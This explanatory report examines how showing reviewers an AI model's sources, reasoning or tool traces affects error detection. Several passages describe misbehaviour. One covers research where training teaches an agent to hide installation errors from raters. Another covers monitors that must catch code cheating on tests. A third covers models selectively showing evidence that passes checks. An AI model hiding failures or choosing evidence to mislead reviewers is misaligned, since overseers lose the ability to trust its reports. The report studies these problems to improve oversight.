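# Showing Reviewers the Evidence an AI Model Used: Effects on Error Detection

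## What a reviewer can be shown, and how error detection is measured

Language models make mistakes when they answer questions, summarise documents, extract data and carry out tasks with many steps. A reviewer, who may be a person or a second AI system, decides whether to accept the work. In output-only review, the reviewer sees only the task and the final output. In evidence-shown review, the reviewer also sees some of the evidence behind the output, which may be the inputs, the sources (documents or passages that the model received or retrieved) or the records of the tools it used. This evidence might help a reviewer catch more errors, but it might also go unread, make a wrong answer look better supported than it is, or lead the reviewer to reject correct work.

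### From the answer alone to the full trace

Suppose an investor asks a model for a company's profit in the last quarter of its financial year. US companies file quarterly reports for the first three quarters and an annual report for the whole year, so the fourth quarter often has to come from a subtraction. The model works as an agent, meaning that it carries out the task in steps by calling tools. It searches a database of filings, opens the annual report and the third-quarter report, and subtracts nine months' profit from the year's profit of $412 million. It answers $125 million. The right answer is $114 million: nine-month profit was $298 million, and the model took $287 million from the next column, which holds the previous year's figure. (The company and its numbers are invented.)

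A reviewer who sees only the answer can check it only against background knowledge. A profit of $125 billion or a loss in a boom year would look odd, but a profit of $125 million would not, even if the correct figure were $114 million.

The next step up is an explanation, text that a model writes to justify its output. Here it might read "$412 million for the year, less $287 million for nine months." The reviewer can check the formula and the subtraction. If the model had divided the annual profit by four, the reviewer would probably catch the mistake here. But the $287 million is still only an assertion. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that such an explanation gives reasons why the answer is correct, which need not be the reasons why the model produced it.

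Citation links add the names of the documents. These can immediately reveal that the model used the wrong document, such as another company's report or last year's, but the reviewer has to click through to find a misread figure. Showing the relevant passages lets the reviewer see the error in this example without clicking, as long as the passages keep their column headings. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about financial documents, describes models that retrieve the right table but read the wrong row, and notes that headers, captions and footnotes often determine what a number means. Showing the whole document adds anything the selected passages left out, such as a second table with a different definition of profit.

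The last thing a reviewer can be shown is the trace, the record of the agent's tool calls and their results, as distinct from the agent's own account of them. It contains the search queries, the pages the agent opened and the code it ran. A reviewer can find a wrong formula there even if the agent's explanation does not reveal it, and can also find mistakes in the search. *FinRetrieval* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is asked about "fiscal Q1 2024", searches for "Q1 2024", and returns the calendar quarter for a company whose fiscal year does not start in January.

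These displays are ordered from less material to more, but a larger display doesn't always include everything in a smaller one. A long trace may hold only fragments of the documents, and no display of what the model used can include a filing it never opened.

Which display matters most depends on the errors models make. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FinVerify*, sorted 190 wrong runs by financial agents according to the earliest cause of the wrong answer. In 145 of them (76%), the cause was missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, and in 32 (17%) it was a wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation. Two were caused by errors of arithmetic, sign or accounting identity. Re-running the agent's calculation would therefore expose very few of the errors, since the arithmetic can be correct even when the revenue figure comes from the wrong period. A language model assigned these categories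 in a single pass and no person validated them, so the percentages are rough, but a large gap between 145 and 2 would remain even if many runs were mislabelled.

Different errors require different displays. One agent calculated −27 + 21 = −6 but reported an increase of $6 million, which anyone who saw the calculation could catch. Another calculated a Caterpillar division's share of total company revenue (19.1%) when it should have used revenue from reportable segments (17.5%). It had retrieved both revenue figures, so a reviewer shown both passages would still have needed to know which figure was the right denominator for the question.

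A reviewer can find a claim's number in the source and still miss an error, because the number may describe something else. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked three agents 540 questions about company filings. One question was how many shares of a games company the Point72 investment group held. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which the filing lists as the holding of one member firm; the group held 2,854,645. The paper calls this type of error "right number, wrong account", and it made up 68% to 82% of each agent's failing claims. A reviewer who only checked that each figure appeared in the filing would accept all of these. The percentage depends on the kind of document and on the scoring rules, which also count correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs. In ordinary financial statements, the closest match to the profit example, such errors affected 0.7% to 5.4% of the claims that the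 scorer could check. In reports of shareholdings, the range was 17% to 34%.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Fin-RATE* that, for questions spanning several years or companies, retrieval persistently returned material from the wrong year or company. A reviewer may then see a passage that agrees perfectly with the answer but is irrelevant to the question.

### Catch rate, false alarm rate and discrimination

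Measuring how well a reviewer detects errors takes two numbers. The catch rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. Discrimination is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate. If it is zero, the reviewer rejects wrong and correct outputs at the same rate, so the verdicts carry no information about errors.

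Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. If reviewers can only accept or reject, the over-reliance rate is 100% minus the catch rate. Some experiments offer other choices. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) let people either use an AI system's prediction or "do more research". People who chose research over a wrong prediction avoided over-reliance but had not necessarily spotted the error.

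Take 100 answers of which 30 are wrong, and five reviewers:

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected (of 30) | Correct answers rejected (of 70) | Accuracy | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 30 | 70 | 30% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Rejects half at random | 15 | 35 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Trusting | 9 | 2 | 77% | 30% | 3% | 27 points |
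| Sceptical | 21 | 14 | 77% | 70% | 20% | 50 points |

A reviewer who accepts every answer catches no errors but still scores 70%, because 70% of the answers are correct. The trusting and sceptical reviewers have the same accuracy, but the sceptical one accepts 9 wrong answers, compared with 21 for the trusting one, and rejects 12 more correct answers.

Something similar happens with real reviewers. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from articles, with 30% of the answers wrong on average. Three groups saw different supporting material, and their accuracy ranged from 81% to 86%, with no significant difference. But the share of answers they accepted, which accuracy alone doesn't show, ranged from 65% among people who saw retrieved passages to 87% among people who saw a model's explanation.

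Statisticians call discrimination Youden's J, a measure from diagnostic testing. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend it for choosing among AI or human judges because, unlike accuracy, it does not depend on how common errors are. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 responses broke a rule. The first judge caught 76% of the violations with a false alarm rate of 15%, and the second caught 57% with a rate of 8%. The second judge had the higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, but the first had the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. The "balanced accuracy" that many papers report equals (J + 1) / 2, so the sceptical reviewer in the table, with a J of 0.50, has a balanced accuracy of 75%.

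J also gives the factor by which a reviewer shrinks real differences between models. If a share *e* of outputs is wrong, a reviewer with catch rate *c* and false alarm rate *f* rejects

*c* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*)

of them. The sceptical reviewer rejects 35% of the work of a model that is wrong 30% of the time, and 25% of the work of a model that is wrong 10% of the time. A true gap of 20 points shows up as 10.

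J gives equal weight to a point of catch rate and a point of false alarm rate. That suits comparing models, which was Collot and colleagues' purpose. It suits an auditor or a hospital less well, since a missed error may do far more harm than a needless second look, or the reverse. When errors are rare, false alarms can also outnumber caught errors. Among 100 answers with 10 wrong, the sceptical reviewer rejects 25, and 18 of those are correct. A study of evidence is hard to use unless it reports both rates. If both rise by the same amount, the evidence has made reviewers more suspicious without helping them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

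### Two early systems that cited their sources

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the two question-answering systems that developed the idea that a model should supply evidence for its own reviewers. Researchers at OpenAI trained GPT-3 to browse the web through text commands, one of which copied a passage from the current page into a list of references. The model then wrote its answer from that list. Human raters chose between pairs of answers, and the researchers used their choices to train the system. The instructions told raters to read each answer with its references, rate how trustworthy the references were and mark how well they supported each claim, before choosing an answer. Raters did not have to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective. Judging a claim against a fixed set of passages is easier, and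 raters agree more often. For most of the project, though, raters could skip every step except the final choice nine times out of ten. Nakano and colleagues also noted that this training rewards a model for picking references that raters find convincing, whether or not they reflect the evidence fairly. They suggested debate as one remedy, with two models arguing for opposing answers before a judge. Later experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer that may be wrong.

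A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presented GopherCite, a DeepMind model that backed each answer with a passage copied word for word from a web page. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in conversation, and whether the quote supported it. The instructions for judging support read, "The evidence must be sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true." Raters who needed any further information had to mark the answer as unsupported. GopherCite's answers met both criteria on 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set that called for explanations. On questions built around common misconceptions, 59% of its answers met both criteria, but only 22% were both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the model replied "wings"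 and quoted a page about the company's slogan, and the raters accepted the quote as support. Menick and colleagues did not try to guarantee that the quote was the reason for the answer, a property researchers call citation faithfulness.

AI products now commonly provide the kind of material those raters worked with. Kim and colleagues list ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot in Bing among the products that attach sources to their answers. Irons and colleagues describe Elicit, a tool for extracting data from research papers, which also shows retrieved passages that match the answer. Warren and colleagues add Consensus and a checking feature in Gemini, both of which display evidence in the same window.

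### Availability, reading and effect

All of these products make evidence available, but reviewers may not read it, and reading it may not improve their verdicts. Studies often merge availability, reading and the effect on verdicts, so a single headline result can mean several things.

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered difficult questions with the help of a model's responses, some of which included clickable sources. People relied less on wrong answers when sources were present. Warren and colleagues report that participants clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time, and they suspect that the reputation of the linked sites influenced participants more than the sites' contents did. The experiment therefore measured the effect of providing links rather than the effect of reading the sources.

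Irons and colleagues used nearly the opposite design. They discarded responses on articles where people appeared not to have used the supporting material, and replaced participants who did this repeatedly. Their results therefore apply to reviewers who open the evidence. This makes them useful for finding out whether reading helps, but not for predicting what happens when a company adds passages to a product. If reading raises the catch rate by 40 percentage points but only a quarter of reviewers read, and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 10 points.

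Warren and colleagues placed two evidence documents inside the task window, one click away. Of their 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. Ease of access is one likely reason for the difference from earlier studies, although the task and instructions also differed. The experiment had no output-only group, so it cannot show how much the evidence changed the verdicts. Opening a document is also only a rough sign that someone read it.

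Within one study, comparing participants who opened the evidence with those who did not would not fill this gap. In the same experiment, participants who trusted the AI system less reported using the evidence more, and people who already doubt an answer may reject it more often regardless of what the document contains. To separate the three questions, an experimenter has to randomly assign participants to see the evidence display or the output alone, record who opens what, and report the catch rate and false alarm rate for all participants, including those who never opened the evidence.

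## Theory: what evidence can add to a review

### The limit set by what the reviewer sees

Suppose a hospital agent is required to look up a patient's potassium level before ordering a replacement dose, but it skips the lookup, orders the dose, and gives the same final answer it would have given after checking. A reviewer who sees only the task and the answer sees the same thing in both cases. Whatever rule the reviewer follows, they are as likely to reject the faulty run as the sound one, so discrimination is zero. A more expert reviewer would do no better, and a stricter one would reject more runs of both kinds.

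In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted faults like this in the records of clinical agents and calls them "view-blind". The catch rate alone can hide the problem. In Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* (2026), an AI judge caught 34% to 76% of such faults, depending on their type, but it flagged records without them just as often.

Most errors do leave some mark on the output. How much a reviewer can make of that mark depends on a quantity from statistics, the total variation distance. Let *x* stand for everything on display, P₁(*x*) for the probability of that display when the output is wrong, and P₀(*x*) for its probability when the output is correct. The distance is

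TV = ½ Σ |P₁(*x*) − P₀(*x*)|,

where the sum runs over all possible displays. It is 0 if wrong and correct work produce every display equally often, and 1 if they have no display in common. No reviewer's discrimination can exceed it.

For the proof, a reviewer's rule is the set of displays the reviewer rejects. The catch rate is the total of P₁ over that set and the false alarm rate is the total of P₀, so discrimination is the total of P₁ − P₀. That total is largest when the set contains exactly the displays that are more likely with an error than without one, and it then equals TV. Rejecting some displays at random part of the time averages over such rules, so it cannot do better. *Thermodynamics of classifiers* (2026) shows that when two cases are equally likely, no test that tells them apart has an error rate below ½(1 − TV). This is the same limit, because the error rate in that setting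 is ½(1 − discrimination).

The question about quarterly profit can serve as an example again, with invented numbers. The reviewer can notice whether the figure looks odd for the company and, if the source passage is shown, whether its column heading gives the right year. Correct answers sometimes come with a wrong heading because the software that extracts passages picked up a neighbouring column.

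| What the reviewer sees | Per 100 wrong answers | Per 100 correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Odd figure, wrong year in heading | 15 | 1 |
| Odd figure, right year | 5 | 4 |
| Plausible figure, wrong year | 55 | 4 |
| Plausible figure, right year | 25 | 91 |

Without the passage, the reviewer sees only that 20 wrong answers and 5 correct ones look odd. Rejecting those answers gives the largest possible gap between the catch rate and the false alarm rate, a distance of 15 points. With the passage, the distance is 66 points. The best rule is then to accept an answer only if its figure is plausible and has the right year, which gives a catch rate of 75% and a false alarm rate of 9%.

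Extra evidence can never lower this limit, because an ideal reviewer can ignore it and apply the old rule. If the headings had been equally reliable for wrong and correct answers, the limit would have stayed at 15.

Real reviewers don't always ignore what they should, and they don't know the probabilities in the table. A reviewer might find the mere presence of a source reassuring, stop asking whether the figure looks odd, never read the heading, and so accept everything. The limit then rises from 15 points to 66, but the reviewer's discrimination falls from 15 to 0. AI reviewers can have the same problem. When Ghafouri added the agent's reasoning to a display that already showed its tool calls and the patient database's responses, six AI judges did no better overall, and their detection of misreported clinical values fell by 18 points.

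### When a model's written reasoning helps

Many models write working text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) worked out how much a monitor can gain from reading this text. A monitor here is an AI reviewer that checks the output for one property, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

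Call the task X, the reasoning Z, the output O and the property Y. An ideal monitor that reads the task and the reasoning is more accurate than an ideal monitor that reads only the task, by an amount δ that satisfies

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)).

The term I(Y; Z | X) is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the property for someone who already knows the task. If it is zero, the reasoning cannot help. If it is 0.02 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information), the gain is at most 20 percentage points. The ceiling is too loose to be useful when the reasoning is informative. For example, text that settles a fifty-fifty question carries 0.69 nats, and the formula gives a ceiling of 118 points, although the largest possible gain is 50.

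It might seem enough that the reasoning really is connected to the output. Anwar and colleagues show that this is necessary but not sufficient, by splitting the connection in two:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

Reasoning that discusses variable names and loops may predict most of a program's text without indicating that the program special-cases its tests. All of the reasoning's information is then in the last term, and none of it helps a monitor detect cheating.

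Practical monitors fall short of the ideal in two ways. A monitor may misjudge which output the reasoning leads to, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. It may also fail to recognise the property in an output it has predicted correctly, which they call elicitation error. They expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, which have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. If so, a more capable monitor or a clearer description of the property should help more than better access to the reasoning.

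The result uses a monitor that sees only the task as its baseline, which limits what we can conclude about ordinary review. In this model the property depends only on the task and the output, so an ideal reviewer who already has the output would gain nothing from the reasoning. A real reviewer might still gain, because the reasoning can point to an error that would otherwise take a long time to find. Some errors, such as the skipped potassium lookup, are also not in the final answer.

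### Opening the evidence as a choice

For a reviewer with other work to do, opening the evidence makes sense only when it is expected to save more time than it takes. Suppose that 10% of outputs are wrong, that reading the source would reveal 80% of the errors, and that a missed error causes 600 minutes of later work, while one caught now takes 10 minutes to repair. Reading the source then saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × (600 − 10) ≈ 47 minutes per output, so it is worth doing if it takes less than that.

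Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, extends this to the question of how long to check. If an error is present, a reviewer who looks for *V* minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−*V*/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. With an error rate *q*, a cost *c* for a missed error and a cost *R* for a repair, the best checking time is

*V* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*).

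If the error rate is below *q*†, checking isn't worth the reviewer's time. With κ at 5 minutes and the costs above, *q*† is 0.85%. A reviewer of a model that is wrong 10% of the time should check for 12.3 minutes, and will still miss errors in 0.85% of outputs. If the model improves until it is wrong only 2% of the time, the best checking time drops to 4.3 minutes but the share of outputs with a missed error stays at 0.85%, so the only benefit of the improvement is saved reviewing time.

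Evidence that speeds up checking can instead make review both faster and more accurate. Suppose displaying the source passage cuts κ from 5 minutes to 1. For the model that is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer now checks for 4.1 minutes and misses errors in 0.17% of outputs.

These results depend on who bears the loss from a missed error. If the reviewer bears only 60 minutes of it and others bear most of the rest, the threshold rises to 10%, and a reviewer who considers only their own loss would not check this model's outputs at all. A reviewer who bears the full loss can also check too little if they trust the model too much. If they think the error rate is 1% when it is 10%, they check for under a minute and let errors through in 8.5% of outputs.

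Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. Checking jumped from none of the figures to all of them near the break-even point, rather than rising smoothly with the error rate as the formula predicts. The model also leaves out false alarms, because its reviewer finds only real errors, so it covers only half of what evidence might change.

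*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tests whether people make this trade-off. Across five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the suggested path highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the error.

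The highlighted path made no difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it reduced over-reliance in mazes of 50 by 50, which take far longer to solve unaided. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in the 25 by 25 mazes, so the result only partly supports their account. In the later studies, over-reliance also fell when the explanation was easier to follow and when correct answers paid more.

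In the maze task, every wrong suggestion came with a visibly broken path, but real explanations often lack such a clear sign of error. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that it matters little whether it faithfully describes how the model got there. They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science that are slow to solve but quick to check once someone supplies a solution. A passage from a trusted source can make the answer to a factual question easy to check in the same way, but highlighting the words that most influenced a judgement about a review's tone cannot, because the reader still has to judge the tone.

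Fok and Weld checked 29 earlier tests of explanations for cases where a person and an AI system together beat either one alone. The explanation let people verify the AI system's answer in five tests, and all five showed this gain. Three of the other 24 also showed it, but in those three people did as well with only the AI system's answer and its confidence. The split is suspiciously clean, and Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public. Still, removing the pattern would take a lot of misclassification.

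They also point out that a faulty explanation doesn't prove an answer wrong. For example, a legal path through a maze proves that the maze has a way out, but an illegal path doesn't prove that it has none. A reviewer who rejects every answer with a faulty explanation will therefore raise some false alarms by rejecting correct answers.

### Training on what raters can see

Reviewers' verdicts can also shape the model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare examples of a model's behaviour, and training makes the preferred behaviour more likely. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the raters see only part of what the model did.

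For a given course of events, let G be its true value to the rater and G_obs the value the rater would estimate from what is visible. A policy π is the rule by which an agent acts. J(π) is the average of G under that policy and J_obs(π) the average of G_obs. Standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons ends up maximising J_obs, which is how good the work looks. Lang and colleagues also define the average overestimation Ē⁺(π), the mean of max(0, G_obs − G), and the average underestimation Ē⁻(π), the mean of max(0, G − G_obs). With these they define two kinds of failure relative to a reference policy π_ref:

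- **Deceptive inflation:** Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). Raters overestimate the policy more, and it looks better to them.
- **Overjustification:** Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). Raters underestimate the policy less, but its true value is lower.

Neither definition requires intention on the agent's part. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same display. Let π\* be a policy that is truly best but does not look best, and let π_obs be one that looks best but is not truly best. Then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π\*.

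The proof uses only the identity Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J. π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π\*, so both sides of the identity are larger for π_obs. Its overestimation must therefore be higher or its underestimation lower.

In the paper's main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Raters see a log. The agent can add a short instruction to discard error messages, so a failed installation leaves nothing in the log. Stopping after the drivers is worth 1, a full success 11, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −4 − *r*, where *r* is an extra penalty for hiding it. A rater who finds no mention of CUDA in the log can't tell whether the agent stopped early or hid a failure, and assigns probability *p*_H to a hidden failure.

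The table shows two cases, both with *r* set to 1. In case A, the installation works half the time and the rater's suspicion *p*_H is 50%. In case B, it works 10% of the time and *p*_H is 90%.

| Policy | A: true value | A: apparent value | B: true value | B: apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
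| Install CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case A, training selects the policy that hides errors because it looks better than honest logging, even though it is worse. This is deceptive inflation. Hiding errors looks better whenever *p*_H < 5/(5 + *r*), which is 83% here. In case B, the rater is suspicious enough to remove that incentive, but a quiet stop now looks like a hidden failure. Training therefore selects an installation that fails nine times out of ten, because the rater can at least see it fail. This is overjustification, and it yields 3.5 points less true value than stopping.

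The rater in this example already has some evidence in the log, but the log omits the commands. A full trace would show whether the agent had stopped or had suppressed an error, so apparent value would equal true value in every row. An incomplete record that the agent can influence may therefore create the wrong incentives even when raters read all of it carefully.

Knowing exactly what raters can see and believe helps to some extent. Lang and colleagues built that knowledge into the training procedure, which then found the truly best policy in three of four test cases where standard training had not. It failed in case A because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not errors are suppressed, so the feedback does not determine how raters would value each kind of installation.

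### Evidence chosen by an interested party

Case B depends on how the rater interprets silence. In a well-known economics paper, *Good News and Bad News*, Paul Milgrom (1981) considered a seller who knows a product's quality and may withhold information but cannot lie. The seller of the best product will disclose. Buyers then infer that silent sellers have something worse, so the seller of the second-best product does better by disclosing too, and the same reasoning continues down to the worst. Buyers therefore learn every product's quality, even though no rule compels disclosure.

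If this carried over to AI systems, reviewers would only have to treat every unsupported claim as false, and training for approval would teach models to show all the relevant evidence. Several assumptions fail:

- Sellers cannot lie, but a model can misquote a source or invent one. Software that copies passages directly from the source restores this assumption for quotations, though not for explanations.
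- Buyers know that the seller has the information. A model may never have opened the relevant filing, so silence can be innocent, as it is when the installation agent simply stops.
- The seller knows the quality of the product. A model that took a figure from the wrong column may have no internal sign that anything is wrong.
- Buyers read every disclosure and penalise silence. Reviewers who save effort may do neither.

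Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, dropped the assumption that the listener can take in everything. In their model, a speaker wants a request granted, and two facts determine whether it should be. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check only one. Glazer and Rubinstein showed how to find the rule, announced in advance, that minimises the listener's mistakes.

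Suppose that an answer is correct only if it uses both the right period and the right definition of profit. Of the wrong answers, 40% have only the period wrong, 40% have only the definition wrong and 20% have both wrong. A reviewer who checks one of the two facts at random catches half of the answers with one fault and all of those with two, which is 60% of wrong answers, with no false alarms. If the model chooses the fact instead, and shows one that will pass whenever it can, the reviewer catches only the answers with two faults, or 20%. Discrimination falls to a third of its previous level, even though the reviewer sees the same amount of evidence and reads it with the same care.

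Sixty points is also the most any rule can achieve here with one check. A reviewer who checks the definition cannot tell an answer with only the period wrong from a correct one, and the same is true of checking the period when only the definition is wrong. So if a rule accepts all correct answers, its probabilities of wrongly accepting these two types must add up to at least one. The reviewer can only shift mistakes from one type to the other. Debate is one way around this limit, since an opposing model has an incentive to point to the fact that would fail.

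A model that makes an ordinary mistake isn't choosing evidence to steer the reviewer, so the gap between 60% and 20% overstates the danger in many cases. But training can lead a model to choose the same kind of evidence without any strategy, as Nakano and colleagues warned about references that raters find convincing. An ordinary mistake can also distort the choice of evidence, because the model is most likely to present the passage that caused the mistake.

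### Verification without seeing the process

The trace may be unnecessary if the reviewer chooses what to check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives conditions under which a person can decide whether to accept a claim without knowing how the model arrived at it.

The running example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no conflicts. The organiser lists all *J* requirements, such as that no speaker has two sessions at once. In each round the organiser draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records, rejecting the schedule if any check fails. If the schedule has a conflict, each draw will pick a violated requirement with probability at least 1/*J*, however persuasive the model's answers are.

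People make mistakes, so let *c* be the lowest probability that the organiser carries out a check correctly. A false claim passes one round with probability at most 1 − *c*/*J*, and *n* rounds with probability at most (1 − *c*/*J*)ⁿ. The organiser accepts the claim once the bound for *n* rounds falls below a chosen limit, say 5%. This guarantee holds even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions. The organiser accepts a true claim with probability at least (*a* × *c*)ⁿ, where *a* is the lowest probability that the model supplies adequate records when asked.

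Under these formulas, with 100 requirements and *c* at 90%, the organiser needs 332 passed checks to reach the 5% limit. The guaranteed chance of accepting a correct schedule after that many rounds is practically zero, because one mistake by the organiser may be enough to reject it. With five requirements, as in the question about quarterly profit, the reviewer can check all five, so random draws are pointless.

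The method works best when one small check can expose almost any error. To test the product of two large matrices, a reviewer can multiply by a random vector and compare the results, which catches a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five of these tests with redoing the multiplication by hand for the same total effort. The five tests accept a wrong product with probability at most 3.3% and a correct one with probability at least 91%. For the full multiplication, these bounds are 6.2% and 94%. The comparison depends on assumed rates of human error, and if the full multiplication is assumed to be less of a burden, it also meets the targets for both rates.

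Few tasks that people give to language models have this structure. The method depends on a complete list of requirements, and for many questions nobody can write one. If the list left out the choice of denominator, the financial agent that divided by total revenue when it should have used revenue from reportable segments would pass every check. The method also needs a minimum level of human reliability that holds for every question, however the model presents its answer. An average success rate from an experiment doesn't establish that minimum, and Zhang and colleagues tested no human reviewers.

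They did run simulations in which one model questioned another, without the prescribed checks or the acceptance rule. On graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of 47 wrong answers and 101 of 151 correct ones without changing them. If everything else counts as a rejection, discrimination was 52 points. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, discrimination for the same pair of models was −7 points, meaning that Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones. Asking questions evidently can't replace checks with a known chance of exposing an error.

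Even when the conditions hold, the organiser uses the speaker and room records, so this is still evidence-shown review. The organiser can do without the trace only because the claim is about the schedule, not how the model made it. In the hospital, a reviewer with the patient's record can check whether the potassium dose was right, but needs a record of the agent's actions to check whether the agent looked up the potassium level first.

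## Whether the evidence shown is the evidence the model used

The conference organiser went back to the original records, but people reviewing an AI system's answer more often start from the sources attached to it, which may not be the ones the system used.

### Received, cited and influential sources

Suppose the model answering the question about quarterly profit receives three documents: the annual report, the third-quarter report and a press release. It answers $125 million and cites the annual report and the press release. But it mistakenly took that figure from the previous year's column in the third-quarter report. A reviewer who opens both cited documents will find nothing wrong, because the model didn't cite the report it misread.

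The sources a model receives, the sources it cites and the sources that affect its answer can differ. A model may ignore a document, cite one that did not affect its answer, or use one without citing it. It may also answer from what it learned in training rather than from any of the documents.

Citation support is whether the cited source backs the statement. Citation faithfulness is whether the model relied on that source when it produced the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes that down, and then cites a document that happens to agree. The citation has support but is not faithful. They call this post-rationalisation. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means that software retrieves documents for the model to answer from.)

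Wallat and colleagues count a citation as faithful only if the model relied on the source and the source supports the statement. Checking these two conditions separately is more useful to a reviewer looking for errors, because a model can rely on a passage and misread it. If the model had cited the third-quarter report for its $287 million figure, the citation would have been faithful, but the report would not have supported the statement.

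### Four ways to link an answer to its evidence

The most common method is to have the model write citations along with its answer. Software numbers the retrieved passages and prompts the model to end each sentence with the number of its source. The model generates that number as text, like the rest of the sentence, and nothing in the procedure forces it to match the passage that influenced the answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) traced which internal components of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, control whether a citation appears. They relied heavily on shallow cues, such as the same entity appearing in the passage and the answer.

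A system can instead add citations after the answer is finished, by searching for passages that support each statement. PaperTrail (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), a tool for questions about research papers, splits both the papers and the answer into individual claims and matches them. It marks claims in the answer that have no match and, unlike ordinary citations, can also reveal claims in the papers that the answer left out. But because the matching starts from a finished answer, it doesn't show how the model arrived at that answer.

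A program can check verbatim quotes, like those in GopherCite, by searching the source for the exact string. If it finds a match, the model did not invent the quotation. An exact quote can still mislead without its context, as a figure does without its column heading. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, measured this loss of context in two open-source research systems that copy snippets from web pages. An AI judge found that 3.8% of the snippets in one system and 6.4% in the other had lost context they needed. Paraphrases can be much less reliable. When the first system summarised all the results of a search in its own words, 62% of the sampled sentences had a factual or citation mistake.

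The last method measures what happens when sources disappear. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, split the text that a model received into sources, usually single sentences, and delete a random selection of them. They do not ask for a new answer. They calculate the probability *p* that the model would write the original statement from what remains, and repeat this with other random selections. They then fit a linear formula to the log-odds of *p*:

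ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*_d*v*_d

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if source *i* stays in and 0 if it is removed, *b* is a constant, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the source's score. The fitting method sets most weights to zero because usually only a handful of sources matter. This keeps the number of deletions small. One example in the paper has 98 sentences and needs only 32 random deletions.

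This example uses the statement "Nine-month profit was $287 million" and two documents, the third-quarter report and the press release. The table gives invented probabilities that the model writes the statement in three situations.

| Documents left in | Only the report contains the figure | Both documents contain it | The model also learned it in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 95% | 95% | 95% |
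| Report only | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Press release only | 2% | 94% | 94% |
| Neither | 2% | 2% | 93% |
| **Score of the report** | 6.8 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| **Score of the press release** | 0 | 3.4 | 0.2 |

When every combination of documents is tested once, a document's score is the average log-odds with it included minus the average without it. In the first situation, probabilities of 95% and 2% correspond to log-odds of 2.9 and −3.9, so the report's score is 6.8.

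Deleting only the report lowers the probability from 95% to 94% whether the press release repeats the figure or the model has memorised it. The method removes sources in combination because deleting both documents together is the only way to distinguish these cases.

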